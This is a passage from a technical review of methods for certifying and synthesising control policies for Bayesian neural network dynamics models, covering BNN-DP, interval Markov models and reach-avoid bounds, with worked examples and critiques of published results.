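The functions $U_\ell$ have no simple form, so Adams and colleagues bound each one above and below by functions that are linear on each of a few regions. If the weights are Gaussian, the input to a hidden unit is Gaussian too, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ that depend on $z$. The average output of a ReLU unit is then $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\tau) + \tau\varphi(\mu/\tau)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and this is easy to bound by linear functions. One region is a box that holds nearly all the probability, and the other is everything outside it. The program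 can split the box further. Because the outside region has its own bound, the result covers the whole Gaussian posterior. The computation needed to split the box finely grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer, but in almost all of their experiments, two regions per hidden layer were enough.

Their main comparison is with the Lagrangian method of Berrada, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. In outline, that method chooses a function $\lambda_\ell$ for each hidden layer, sets $\lambda_{K+1} = h$, and uses the inequality

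$$\min_{x \in T} \mathbb E_w\bigl[h(f^w(x))\bigr] \;\ge\; \min_{x \in T} \mathbb E\bigl[\lambda_1(z_1) \mid x\bigr] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \min_{z}\Bigl\{\mathbb E\bigl[\lambda_{\ell+1}(z_{\ell+1}) \mid z_\ell = z\bigr] - \lambda_\ell(z)\Bigr\}.$$

This holds for any choice of the functions, since the $\lambda$ terms cancel when we add up the layers. If we choose $\lambda_\ell = U_\ell$, every term in the sum is 0 and the bound is exact. In practice the program searches over simple families of functions, so the bound is only as tight as the best choice in those families.

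The minimum over $z$ covers every value that a layer can produce, and these values are unbounded when the weights are Gaussian. The method therefore cuts the posterior off at a few standard deviations per weight. Adams and colleagues point out that for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, a cut at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior, so the result is a bound for a much narrower posterior. For a table entry, we can correct this by multiplying the result by the share of the posterior that the cut keeps, because next-step bounds are never negative. A cut at five standard deviations keeps about 99.85% for a network of that size, but the bounds are looser.

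On regression data from a robot arm, with one hidden layer of 64 units, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average output was 0.044 for BNN-DP and 0.7 for the Lagrangian method with the posterior cut off at five standard deviations. With three layers of 256 units, the gaps were 69 and 3.4 million, both too wide to be useful, even though the input boxes were 20 times smaller. Adams and colleagues, who developed BNN-DP, report that on images of clothing it certified input changes 93% larger on average than the Lagrangian method did, and ran about 1,000 times faster. They also found that the Lagrangian method certified slightly larger changes on convolutional networks.

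### Can BNN-DP fill a table entry?

BNN-DP as published can't do this, because the average output doesn't determine the probability of landing in a set. If half of the networks send the puck into the left wall and half into the right wall, the average prediction can be in the middle of the goal even though no network sends the puck into the goal.

A different $h$ would solve this. Let $h(y)$ be the expected next-step bound if the network's prediction is $y$:

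$$h(y) = \sum_{q'} K_{k+1}(q')\; \Pr\bigl[y + v \in q'\bigr],$$

where $v$ is the Gaussian noise and each probability is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities. The minimum of $\mathbb E_w[h(f^w(x))]$ over a cell is then exactly the right-hand side of the inequality at the start of this section. Adams and colleagues note that their method extends to any $h$ that linear functions can bound. For the output layer, they also prove a simpler bound, which multiplies the smallest $h$ in each region by the probability of landing there.

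Such an entry would remove two sources of looseness. The average includes the noise exactly, so the bound needs no noise box or factor $\eta^n$. The minimum over states comes after the average over networks, so a network that fails at one end of the cell still contributes to the average at the other. For the cart's near cell one step before the end, an exact calculation would give 0.968, the true value at the worst state, instead of 0.826.

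The amount of computation is harder to predict. The function $h$ can have thousands of jumps, one at each cell boundary, and it changes at every backward step, so the program has to bound it again each time. The recursion also has to run through all the layers for every cell. If the policy is a neural network, the action depends on the state too, and the program must either carry this dependence through the layers or enclose the action in a box. None of the papers on BNN-DP or reach-avoid reports trying this.

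The layer recursion and the time recursion are easy to confuse because both run backward and compute expected values. The layer recursion starts at the output of one network and ends at its input, so it covers a single time step. The time recursion starts at the horizon $N$, and each of its steps would call the layer recursion once per cell. The puck's network has one hidden layer, so each call goes back through two layers of weights. With fresh weights at every step, we could in principle join all 50 steps into one network with 100 layers of random weights and run a single recursion. But a table of cells works only for the four state variables, not for the 50 hidden units, so BNN-DP uses a few linear pieces inside the network.

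Applying the same idea to the output layer alone takes less computation. If the posterior is Gaussian with independent weights, the next state is Gaussian given the current state and the hidden-layer weights. We can therefore treat the output weights as extra noise and widen the noise box using the largest variance that the hidden units allow. In the puck example with standard deviation 0.001 for each output weight, the output weights add about 0.01 to each side of the box instead of 0.104. The weight intervals have to cover only the 350 hidden-layer parameters instead of all 554. The soundness proof is the same except that the output weights move from the outer integral to the inner one.

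### Interval Markov models

An interval Markov decision process is a finite model in which the transition probabilities are known only up to a lower and an upper limit. To build one from a partition, we compute limits for each pair of cells and each action such that

$$L(q,q') \;\le\; T(q' \mid x,u) \;\le\; U(q,q') \quad \text{for every } x \in q.$$

One extra state with value 0 stands for everything outside $S$ and $G$. For a fixed policy there is only one action to consider per cell, and the backward step is

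$$K_k(q) = \min_{p}\ \sum_{q'} p(q')\,K_{k+1}(q') \quad \text{subject to } L(q,q') \le p(q') \le U(q,q'),\ \ \sum_{q'} p(q') = 1.$$

The minimum is usually described as an adversary choosing the worst distribution the limits allow. The true distribution from any state in the cell satisfies the limits, so the minimum can't exceed the expected next-step bound under that distribution, and the resulting bound is sound. The minimum is easy to find without an optimisation solver. Every destination first gets its lower limit, and the remaining probability then goes to destinations in increasing order of next-step bound, filling each up to its upper limit until none is left.

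For the cart's far cell at time 0, we can compute the limits from the same certificates as before, with the noise box at $\eta = 0.99$. The lower limit for a destination is 0.99 times the probability of the weights that send the whole cell there. The upper limit is 1 minus 0.99 times the probability of the weights that keep the whole cell out of it.

| Destination | Next-step bound | Lower limit | Upper limit | Worst distribution |
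|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.267 | 0.0002 |
| Near | 0.826 | 0.665 | 0.9998 | 0.902 |
| Middle | 0.0215 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Far | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The bound is $0.0002 + 0.902 \times 0.826 + 0.078 \times 0.0215 \approx 0.747$. This is slightly lower than the bounds from the best single threshold (0.761) and the smallest-value rule (0.763). The 1% of noise outside the box causes the difference. The smallest-value rule counts this 1% as a failure once, but the pairwise limits add it to the upper limit of every destination, so the adversary can place 1% each on the unsafe state, the far cell and the middle cell.

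In general, if both methods use the same weight intervals and noise box, the pairwise limits never give a higher bound than the smallest-value rule. Each weight interval has a list of cells where the next state may land, and the smallest-value rule uses the worst distribution consistent with these lists. Every distribution consistent with the lists also satisfies the pairwise limits, but some distributions that satisfy the limits are inconsistent with the lists. The interval model therefore minimises over a larger set.

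The advantage of interval models comes from computing the limits more accurately. In the cart example, numerical calculation gives the exact smallest and largest transition probabilities over the far cell: 0.0016 and 0.099 to the goal, 0.901 and 0.991 to the near cell, and 0 and 0.025 to the middle cell. With equally exact limits at time 1, the bound at time 0 is 0.947, higher than the smallest-value rule can reach at this $\eta$ even with infinitely small cells.

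The main drawback is memory use. The puck's 30,625 cells form 938 million pairs, and storing two limits per pair in double precision takes 15 gigabytes for one action per cell, or 1.5 terabytes for 100 candidate actions. Most transitions have almost zero probability, so a practical program stores limits only for nearby destinations and assigns the remaining probability to the unsafe state. With 625 such destinations per cell (five per dimension), the limits take about 300 megabytes plus an index. The levels rule and the smallest-value rule need only two rows of the table, about half a megabyte, but they repeat the network passes at each step unless the program stores the output boxes. With stored limits, the backward pass doesn't evaluate the network, as long as the policy doesn't change over time.

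Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) built such a model for neural networks with fixed weights and Gaussian noise, in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They bounded the network over each cell with linear functions to get the limits on the transition probabilities. Fixed weights make this step simple because the next state is Gaussian around $f(x)$. Once we have a box that contains $f(x)$ for the whole cell, the limits for each destination follow from one-dimensional normal probabilities. Each of these is highest when the mean is at the centre of the destination's range and falls as the mean moves away, so its largest and smallest values occur at the points of the box nearest to and farthest from that centre.

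With an HMC posterior, a BNN is an average of $M$ fixed networks, so we can compute bounds for each network and average them. This is sound and needs no noise box. For the puck, 500 samples and 625 destinations per cell require about 19 billion probabilities, which is feasible on a graphics card if the program computes them only once. A Gaussian posterior is harder, because each weight interval needs its own bounds and the posterior probability of the weights outside these intervals must be added to every upper bound.

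A brief search for interval Markov models of BNN dynamics found only the backward method of Wicker and colleagues, which doesn't use such models. The search was too narrow to rule out a paper from 2025 or 2026 that applies interval models or BNN-DP to the reach-avoid problem.

### Verifiers for fixed networks with random inputs

Recent work on probabilistic verification mostly concerns networks with fixed weights and a random input. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether the output of such a network lies in a half-space with at least a given probability. The method picks a ReLU unit whose input can have either sign and splits the problem by that sign. It bounds the probability of each case with linear functions, adds up the results, and repeats until the bounds are tight enough to decide. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound, and that it is complete for ReLU networks,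 so it confirms every true statement.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, split the input space instead. They sample inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fit a regression tree to them, whose leaves are boxes. A bound-propagation tool then classifies each box as safe, unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The algorithm keeps splitting the undecided box with the highest probability. The paper reports speedups of up to 10 times over basic branch and bound.

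These tools are not enough for random weights. If we treat the weights as extra random inputs, the puck network gains 554 input dimensions and multiplies some of its inputs by each other, so it is no longer piecewise linear even after we fix the sign of every ReLU unit. The tools also average over the input, but the state in a one-step certificate is not random, and the bound has to hold at the worst state in the cell.

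Verifiers that check a fixed network against the worst input in a box are older, more mature and a better fit. Each sample from an HMC posterior is a fixed network, so such a verifier can decide exactly whether the sample sends the whole cell into the target, whereas IBP may reject the sample because its output box is loose. The exact test can take far longer than an IBP pass, so it makes sense to use it only for samples that IBP rejects, in cells whose low bounds reduce the bounds of many other cells.

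## Choosing the policy that maximises the bound

The backward pass that computes the bound for a given policy can also choose the policy. At each time step and cell, the program computes the bound for every available action, keeps the action with the highest bound, and writes that bound into the table for use at the previous time step.

### The recursion with a choice of action

Wicker and colleagues call a policy maximally certified if no other policy gives a higher $K_0$ in any cell. Their theorem computes such a policy with the usual recursion plus a maximum over the action set $\mathcal U$. For a cell in $S$,

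$$K^*_k(q) = \sup_{u \in \mathcal U}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\; \eta^n \int_{H^{q,u}_{k,i}} p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

where $H^{q,u}_{k,i}$ is the projecting weight set when the system takes action $u$ everywhere in the cell. (This is the theorem whose printed version has $v_i$ in place of $v_{i-1}$.) Cells in the goal keep the value 1. The policy takes the best action in each cell, and because the best action can change with $k$, it is a table with one row per time step.

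The theorem relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which lets us optimise each step separately if a better result later never makes an earlier step worse. This condition fails for projecting weight sets with upper limits. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and every network sends a cell $q$ partly into cell A and partly into cell B. The bound for B is 0.55. In A, one action gives 0.55 and another gives 0.65. The recursion picks the action that gives 0.65, so the destinations of $q$ lie on both sides of 0.6, no network belongs to any weight set, and the bound for $q$ is 0. With the action that gives 0.55, all the networks would fall in the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and for the puck the bound would be $0.961 \times 0.4 \approx 0.38$. The recursion's policy is therefore not maximally certified, contrary to the theorem.

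The smallest-value rule fixes this. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ takes one action per cell and that $K^\pi_{k+1} \le K^*_{k+1}$ in every cell. Replacing $K^\pi_{k+1}$ with $K^*_{k+1}$ cannot lower the smallest next-step bound of any weight interval, so $K^\pi_k(q)$ is at most the value that the action $\pi_k(q)$ gets with $K^*_{k+1}$. That value is at most $K^*_k(q)$, which is the maximum over all actions. Since $K^\pi_N = K^*_N$, induction gives $K^\pi_0 \le K^*_0$ in every cell.

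Policies that vary within a cell cannot improve the bound under IBP, because the output box for a box of actions contains the output box for each single action in it. With exact output ranges, they could. For example, across one velocity cell of the puck, the next velocity varies by 0.074, and a unit of force changes it by 0.07. A force that falls by about 1.06 across the cell would cancel this variation, and the allowed forces span a range of 2. Smaller cells recover some of this improvement.

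### The cart with a choice of pushes

Let the cart from the earlier example add a push toward the dock, so that $x' = wx - u + v$ with $u$ equal to 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The posterior, the noise box and the three cells stay the same. The smallest-value rule gives these bounds, with the best action for each cell in bold:

| Time | Cell | $u = 0$ | $u = 0.05$ | $u = 0.10$ | $u = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
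| 1 | Near | 0.826 | **0.963** | 0.019 | 0 |
| 1 | Middle | 0.021 | 0.244 | 0.732 | **0.802** |
| 1 | Far | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.064 | **0.300** |
| 0 | Near | **0.984** | 0.964 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 0 | Middle | 0.954 | 0.962 | **0.979** | 0.825 |
| 0 | Far | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.955 | **0.964** |

The rows for time 0 use the best values from the rows for time 1. In the middle cell, the best push is 0.15 with one step left and 0.10 with two. A hard push risks hitting the dock, but at the last step that risk is worth taking because stopping short is also a failure. With two steps left, a cart that stops short after the first can still dock on the second. Without any pushes, the bounds at time 0 were 0.961, 0.821 and 0.763.

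### Why a higher bound can mean a lower probability

The soundness proof holds for any policy, so the certificate is valid regardless of how the policy was chosen. Wicker and colleagues claim only that the policy's true reach-avoid probability is at least the improved bound, and they note that the policy may not be globally optimal.

The policy that maximises the bound can have a much lower true probability of success than the best policy. Consider a system with a one-dimensional state, one step before the end, with $\eta = 0.99$. With action A, every network's prediction lands inside the goal, $2.4\sigma$ from its edge. The noise carries the state over the edge with probability 0.008, so A succeeds with probability 0.992. But the noise box extends $2.58\sigma$ from the prediction, which is past the edge, so no network passes the test and the bound is 0. With action B, the predictions of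 networks with 70% of the posterior probability land in the middle of the goal, and the rest hit a wall. B succeeds with probability 0.70 and its bound is 0.693, so the recursion picks B.

With $\eta = 0.95$, the noise box reaches only $1.96\sigma$, A gets a bound of 0.95, and the recursion picks A. When the program chooses actions, a poor $\eta$ can therefore lead to a worse policy as well as a looser bound. Several values of $\eta$ are worth trying for each action.

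A high bound limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. If $K^*_0$ is 0.96 in some cell, no policy can beat the chosen one there by more than 0.04, since no probability exceeds 1. If $K^*_0$ is 0.3, the best policy might succeed almost always, and we couldn't tell from the table.

Wicker and colleagues state the problem as finding the policy with the highest true reach-avoid probability, but then write that a maximally certified policy solves it if its bound exceeds $1 - \delta$ everywhere. That condition only guarantees that the policy's probability is within $\delta$ of the highest. The claim was correct for their 2021 paper, where the problem was only to get the probability above $1 - \delta$.

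### The tabular algorithm

The search for the best action is not convex, so the published algorithm cuts the action set into equal parts and tries the midpoint of each. For one cell and one time step, it does the following:

```
 1  best_action = 0, best_score = 0
 2  for each action u in the grid:
 3      score = 0
 4      repeat n_s times:
 5          draw w' from the posterior
 6          X = output box for q, u, w' and the noise box
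 7          score = score + (smallest K*[k+1] in X) / n_s
 8      if score > best_score:
 9          best_score = score, best_action = u
10  return best_action
```

For the puck, the grid has 100 force vectors that cover the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and $n_s$ is 250.

Line 7 uses the smallest-value rule without the noise factor $\eta^n$, which avoids the problem with levels. The resulting score is not a bound, so the algorithm must still certify the chosen action before it writes $K^*_k(q)$ into the table.

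Line 7 is different in the preprint by Wicker and colleagues. It sums $m/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the smallest next-step bound, and does not divide by $n_s$. The sum can reach 125 with 250 samples, so it is not a probability, and it can rank actions differently from the average of $m$. If one action gives $m = 0.5$ for every network, and another gives 1 for 55% of the networks and 0 for the rest, the averages of $m$ are 0.5 and 0.55. The averages of $m/(1+m)$ are 0.33 and 0.275, so the first action scores higher in the preprint's version. Anyone who reproduces the results should use the journal's version, although it is unclear which one the experiments used.

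Several smaller choices in the algorithm are easy to improve:

- Line 5 draws new networks for every action. With 250 independent draws, the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.03, so luck will often decide between two similar actions. Using the same networks for all actions removes much of this noise. With an HMC posterior, the program can use all the stored samples.
- If every action scores 0, the algorithm returns the zero action, and the puck coasts. The learned policy's action would be a better default. It cannot lower the bound, which is 0 anyway, and it may raise the true probability in cells that the method cannot certify.
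- If two actions tie, the first in the list wins. Wicker and colleagues mention odd-looking actions in the top right corner of the layout with one obstacle, where two directions are equally good. With sampled scores, neighbouring cells there may choose opposite directions.

If the learned policy takes one action per cell, adding that action to the grid can guarantee that the new policy's bound is at least as high as the learned policy's in every cell. The program must certify both policies by the smallest-value rule with the same weight intervals. In each cell, it must certify both the learned action and the top-scoring action and keep the one with the higher bound. The published algorithm has no such guarantee because its grid does not include the learned actions.

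### The cost of the action grid

If each of the $c$ action dimensions is divided into $t$ parts, the program tries $t^c$ actions per cell, and the number of evaluations grows from $Nm^n$ to $t^c N m^n$. With ten parts per dimension, the program tries the 100 vectors for the puck's two forces, 1,000 for a hovercraft with three controls, and 10,000 for a puck that moves in four dimensions.

For the puck, the grid of actions is fine compared with the cells. If the forces are spaced 0.2 apart, neighbouring actions lead to next velocities that differ by 0.014, less than a fifth of the width of a velocity cell. A grid with half as many forces per dimension would probably do almost as well in a quarter of the time. The bound is valid whichever action the search picks, so a program can start with a coarse grid and refine it around the best action. Cutting each part into three rather than two keeps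 the old midpoints in the new grid.

The published running times do not show the factor of 100. Certification took 6 hours and synthesis took 8. With 30,625 cells, 50 steps, 100 actions and 250 samples, synthesis would compute 38 billion output boxes, which leaves 68 microseconds for each in 8 hours on 90 cores. The estimate for certification was 2.5 milliseconds per sample, about 37 times as long. The synthesis program may have processed the actions in batches or skipped cells with no chance of a positive bound. Either way, the two times cannot be used to predict how running time grows with the number of actions.

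### Training a neural policy instead

For systems with many controls, Wicker and colleagues replace the table with neural networks, one for each time step, and train them in the same backward order. The network for time $k$ starts from the trained weights of the network for time $k+1$. For the puck, training updates 15,000 actions in parallel by gradient descent.

The loss needs two sets of states, defined by a threshold $p_t$. The set $A_k$ contains the states whose next-step bound is at least $p_t$, and $R_k$ those whose bound is at most $1 - p_t$. Training should move the predicted next state toward $A_k$ and away from $R_k$. The threshold has to be above 0.5, or some states belong to both sets. Writing $d(y, X)$ for the distance from a point $y$ to the nearest point of a set $X$, the printed loss is

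$$\mathcal L(x, \theta_k) = -\alpha\, d\Bigl(\sum_{w \in \bar W} f^w(x, \pi_k(x)),\, A_k\Bigr) + (1-\alpha)\, d\Bigl(\sum_{w \in \bar W} f^w(x, \pi_k(x)),\, R_k\Bigr),$$

where $\theta_k$ are the policy's weights, $\bar W$ is a set of networks sampled from the posterior, and $\alpha = 0.25$.

Minimising this loss does the opposite of what the text describes. It raises the distance to the good states and lowers the distance to the bad ones, so the signs have to be swapped. The sum over networks is also wrong as printed, because ten networks that each predict a position of 0.1 add up to a position of 1. Dividing by the number of networks fixes the scale, but the average prediction can lie in the goal when no single prediction does. It is safer to average the distances:

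$$\mathcal L(x, \theta_k) = \frac{1}{|\bar W|} \sum_{w \in \bar W} \Bigl[\alpha\, d\bigl(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)), A_k\bigr) - (1-\alpha)\, d\bigl(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)), R_k\bigr)\Bigr].$$

If a prediction lands among the bad states, the second distance is 0 and only the first term acts, pulling the prediction toward the good states. Once it lands among the good states, the first distance is 0 and the second term pushes it away from the edge, which helps because the output box has to fit inside the good states too.

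The robust version of the loss replaces $\mathcal L(x, \theta_k)$ with its largest value over all starting states within a given radius of $x$, as in adversarial training for image classifiers. This is meant to make the policy work for a whole cell. Bound propagation gives an upper limit on this maximum that gradient descent can minimise. A ball around the centre of a standard puck cell needs a radius of 0.058 to cover the corners. Wicker and colleagues report only one radius, 0.025, for a 12-dimensional version of the puck.

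In 2021, Wicker and colleagues took a more direct route and trained a neural policy by gradient descent on a task reward and the lower bound together, because they considered the bound differentiable. The limits of each output box are differentiable, but the computed bound depends on the policy only through which cells each box touches. A small change in an action therefore usually leaves the bound unchanged, and the gradient is 0. Gradient descent on the bound needs a smooth function in place of the table of cell bounds. The distances in the 2024 loss avoid this problem because they change with every small movement of the prediction.

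In both versions, training only proposes a policy. The certificate comes from a separate backward pass.

### Results for the puck

The 2024 experiments by Wicker and colleagues compare two policies on each of three obstacle layouts. The learned policy comes from ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, with a reward for moving toward the goal and a penalty for being close to obstacles. The synthesised policy comes from the tabular algorithm and uses the same BNN. The simulated success rates are averages over 500 trajectories, and the bounds are averages over the state space. Coverage is the share of states with a bound above 0. The last column is the average bound divided by the coverage, which gives the mean bound over the covered states.

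| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Coverage | Mean bound where positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| One obstacle | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 | 0.40 |
| Three obstacles | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.96 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.98 |
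| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 | 0.78 |

Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. The article's introduction gives certified probabilities as "eight to nine times higher", but nothing in the table matches that figure.

On the first two layouts, coverage rose by less than a third, and most of the gain came from states that already had a low positive bound. On Zigzag, by contrast, coverage grew almost fivefold. Goal states have the bound 1 under any policy, so if the averages include them, a policy that certifies nothing outside the goal has an average bound equal to its coverage. The learned policy's average bound on Zigzag, 0.189, nearly equals its coverage, 0.193, so its certificate may have covered little more than the goal and the cells next to it.

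Synthesis also raised the simulated success rates. This is better evidence that the policy improved, because those rates do not depend on how loose the bound is. With 500 trajectories, the sampling error is at most about 0.04, so the increases are too large to be chance. Wicker and colleagues say they occur because the reward only discourages driving through an obstacle, whereas the recursion counts it as failure.

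It is unclear how much of the gain comes from maximising a guaranteed bound, because the synthesised policy also has a stricter objective, a separate action for every time step, and smaller cells. The learned table for Zigzag has only 25 × 25 × 3 × 3 entries, so one action covers a velocity range of 0.2, compared with 0.08 in the certification cells. A fair test would add a third policy, found by dynamic programming on the same cells with estimated success probabilities in place of bounds. If it did as well in simulation, the only benefit of using the bound would be the certificate. Neither paper includes such a policy, and the tables give one result per layout, with no spread over training runs.

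### Results for the car and the hovercraft

In their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues compare bounds and simulations more directly, because they average the bound only over the cells where the simulated trajectories start, which are close to the goal.

| Agent and task | Learned, simulated | Learned, certified | Synthesised, simulated | Synthesised, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacles | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
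| Kinematic car, Zigzag | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacles | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

For the learned policies, the bound is 0.21 to 0.33 below the simulated rate. For the synthesised policies, the gap is 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft and 0.15 for the car. The hovercraft's bound, 0.971, is the value above the one-step ceiling discussed earlier. The paper reports 100 simulated trajectories per estimate, but 100 trajectories cannot give a rate of 0.738, so the program probably averaged several batches. If the hovercraft succeeded in all 100 trajectories, its true probability could still be as low as 0.97, so the gap of 0.03 would be within the sampling error.

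In some states, the puck's learned controller did not push hard enough in the negative horizontal direction, and the synthesised actions corrected this. The car and the hovercraft already succeeded in every simulation, so synthesis could improve only the bound. It seems to have found policies that are easier to certify, for instance ones that leave more room for the output box, without visibly changing how often the systems succeed.

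### How far the evidence goes

For the puck with one obstacle, the plotted trajectories start from one initial state, while the average bound covers every position and velocity in the table, including combinations the puck may never reach. The gap between 0.94 and 0.789 therefore doesn't measure how loose the bound is. A user who wants to launch the puck from a known place needs the bound for that cell, which the 2024 tables don't include.

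An average over cells also does not show how the bounds are distributed. An average of 0.6 could mean that every state has a bound of 0.6, or that 62% of the states have a bound near 0.96 and the rest have a bound of zero. From the table, the layout with three obstacles appears close to the second case. The difference matters for safety decisions, because in the second case the user can restrict the puck to the certified region.

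A cell can count as covered even when its bound is very low. With an HMC posterior of 500 samples, a cell next to the goal is covered if just one sampled network sends all of it into the goal, which gives a bound of only 0.002. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading coverage together with the average bound and the plots. The share of non-goal cells with a bound above 0.5 or 0.9 would be more useful than either coverage or the average bound.

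All the systems in the two tables are small. The car has three state variables, the puck four and the hovercraft four or five, and the equations of each fit in a few lines. The puck's motion is linear. Only the obstacles and the BNN's sigmoid units make its problem non-linear, and an engineer who knew the equations could solve it with standard methods. The puck is a good test of the certification method because the right answer is easy to find, but it is weak evidence about robots whose motion is hard to model. The 2021 paper also trained policies for two simulated robots with 8 and 23 state variables, but its table of synthesis results doesn't include them.

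The largest test of synthesis uses a neural policy on the 12-dimensional puck, and Wicker and colleagues report a strong improvement over the learned policy. However, this test covers only one step, like the 48-dimensional one, so it does not test the backward pass.
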